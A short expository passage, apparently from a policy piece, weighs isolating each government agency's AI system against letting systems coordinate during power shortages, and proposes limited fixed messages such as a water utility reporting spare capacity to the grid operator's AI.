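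Giving each agency a separate system is the strongest protection against one fault or one intruder reaching the whole government. It is also the most expensive option, which is partly why Estonia is moving away from it. Separation also makes it harder for the systems to coordinate when electricity runs short on a cold evening. One compromise is to let them exchange a few fixed messages. For example, the water company's system could report that it can spare 20 megawatts until nine o'clock, without giving the grid company's AI access to its pumps.
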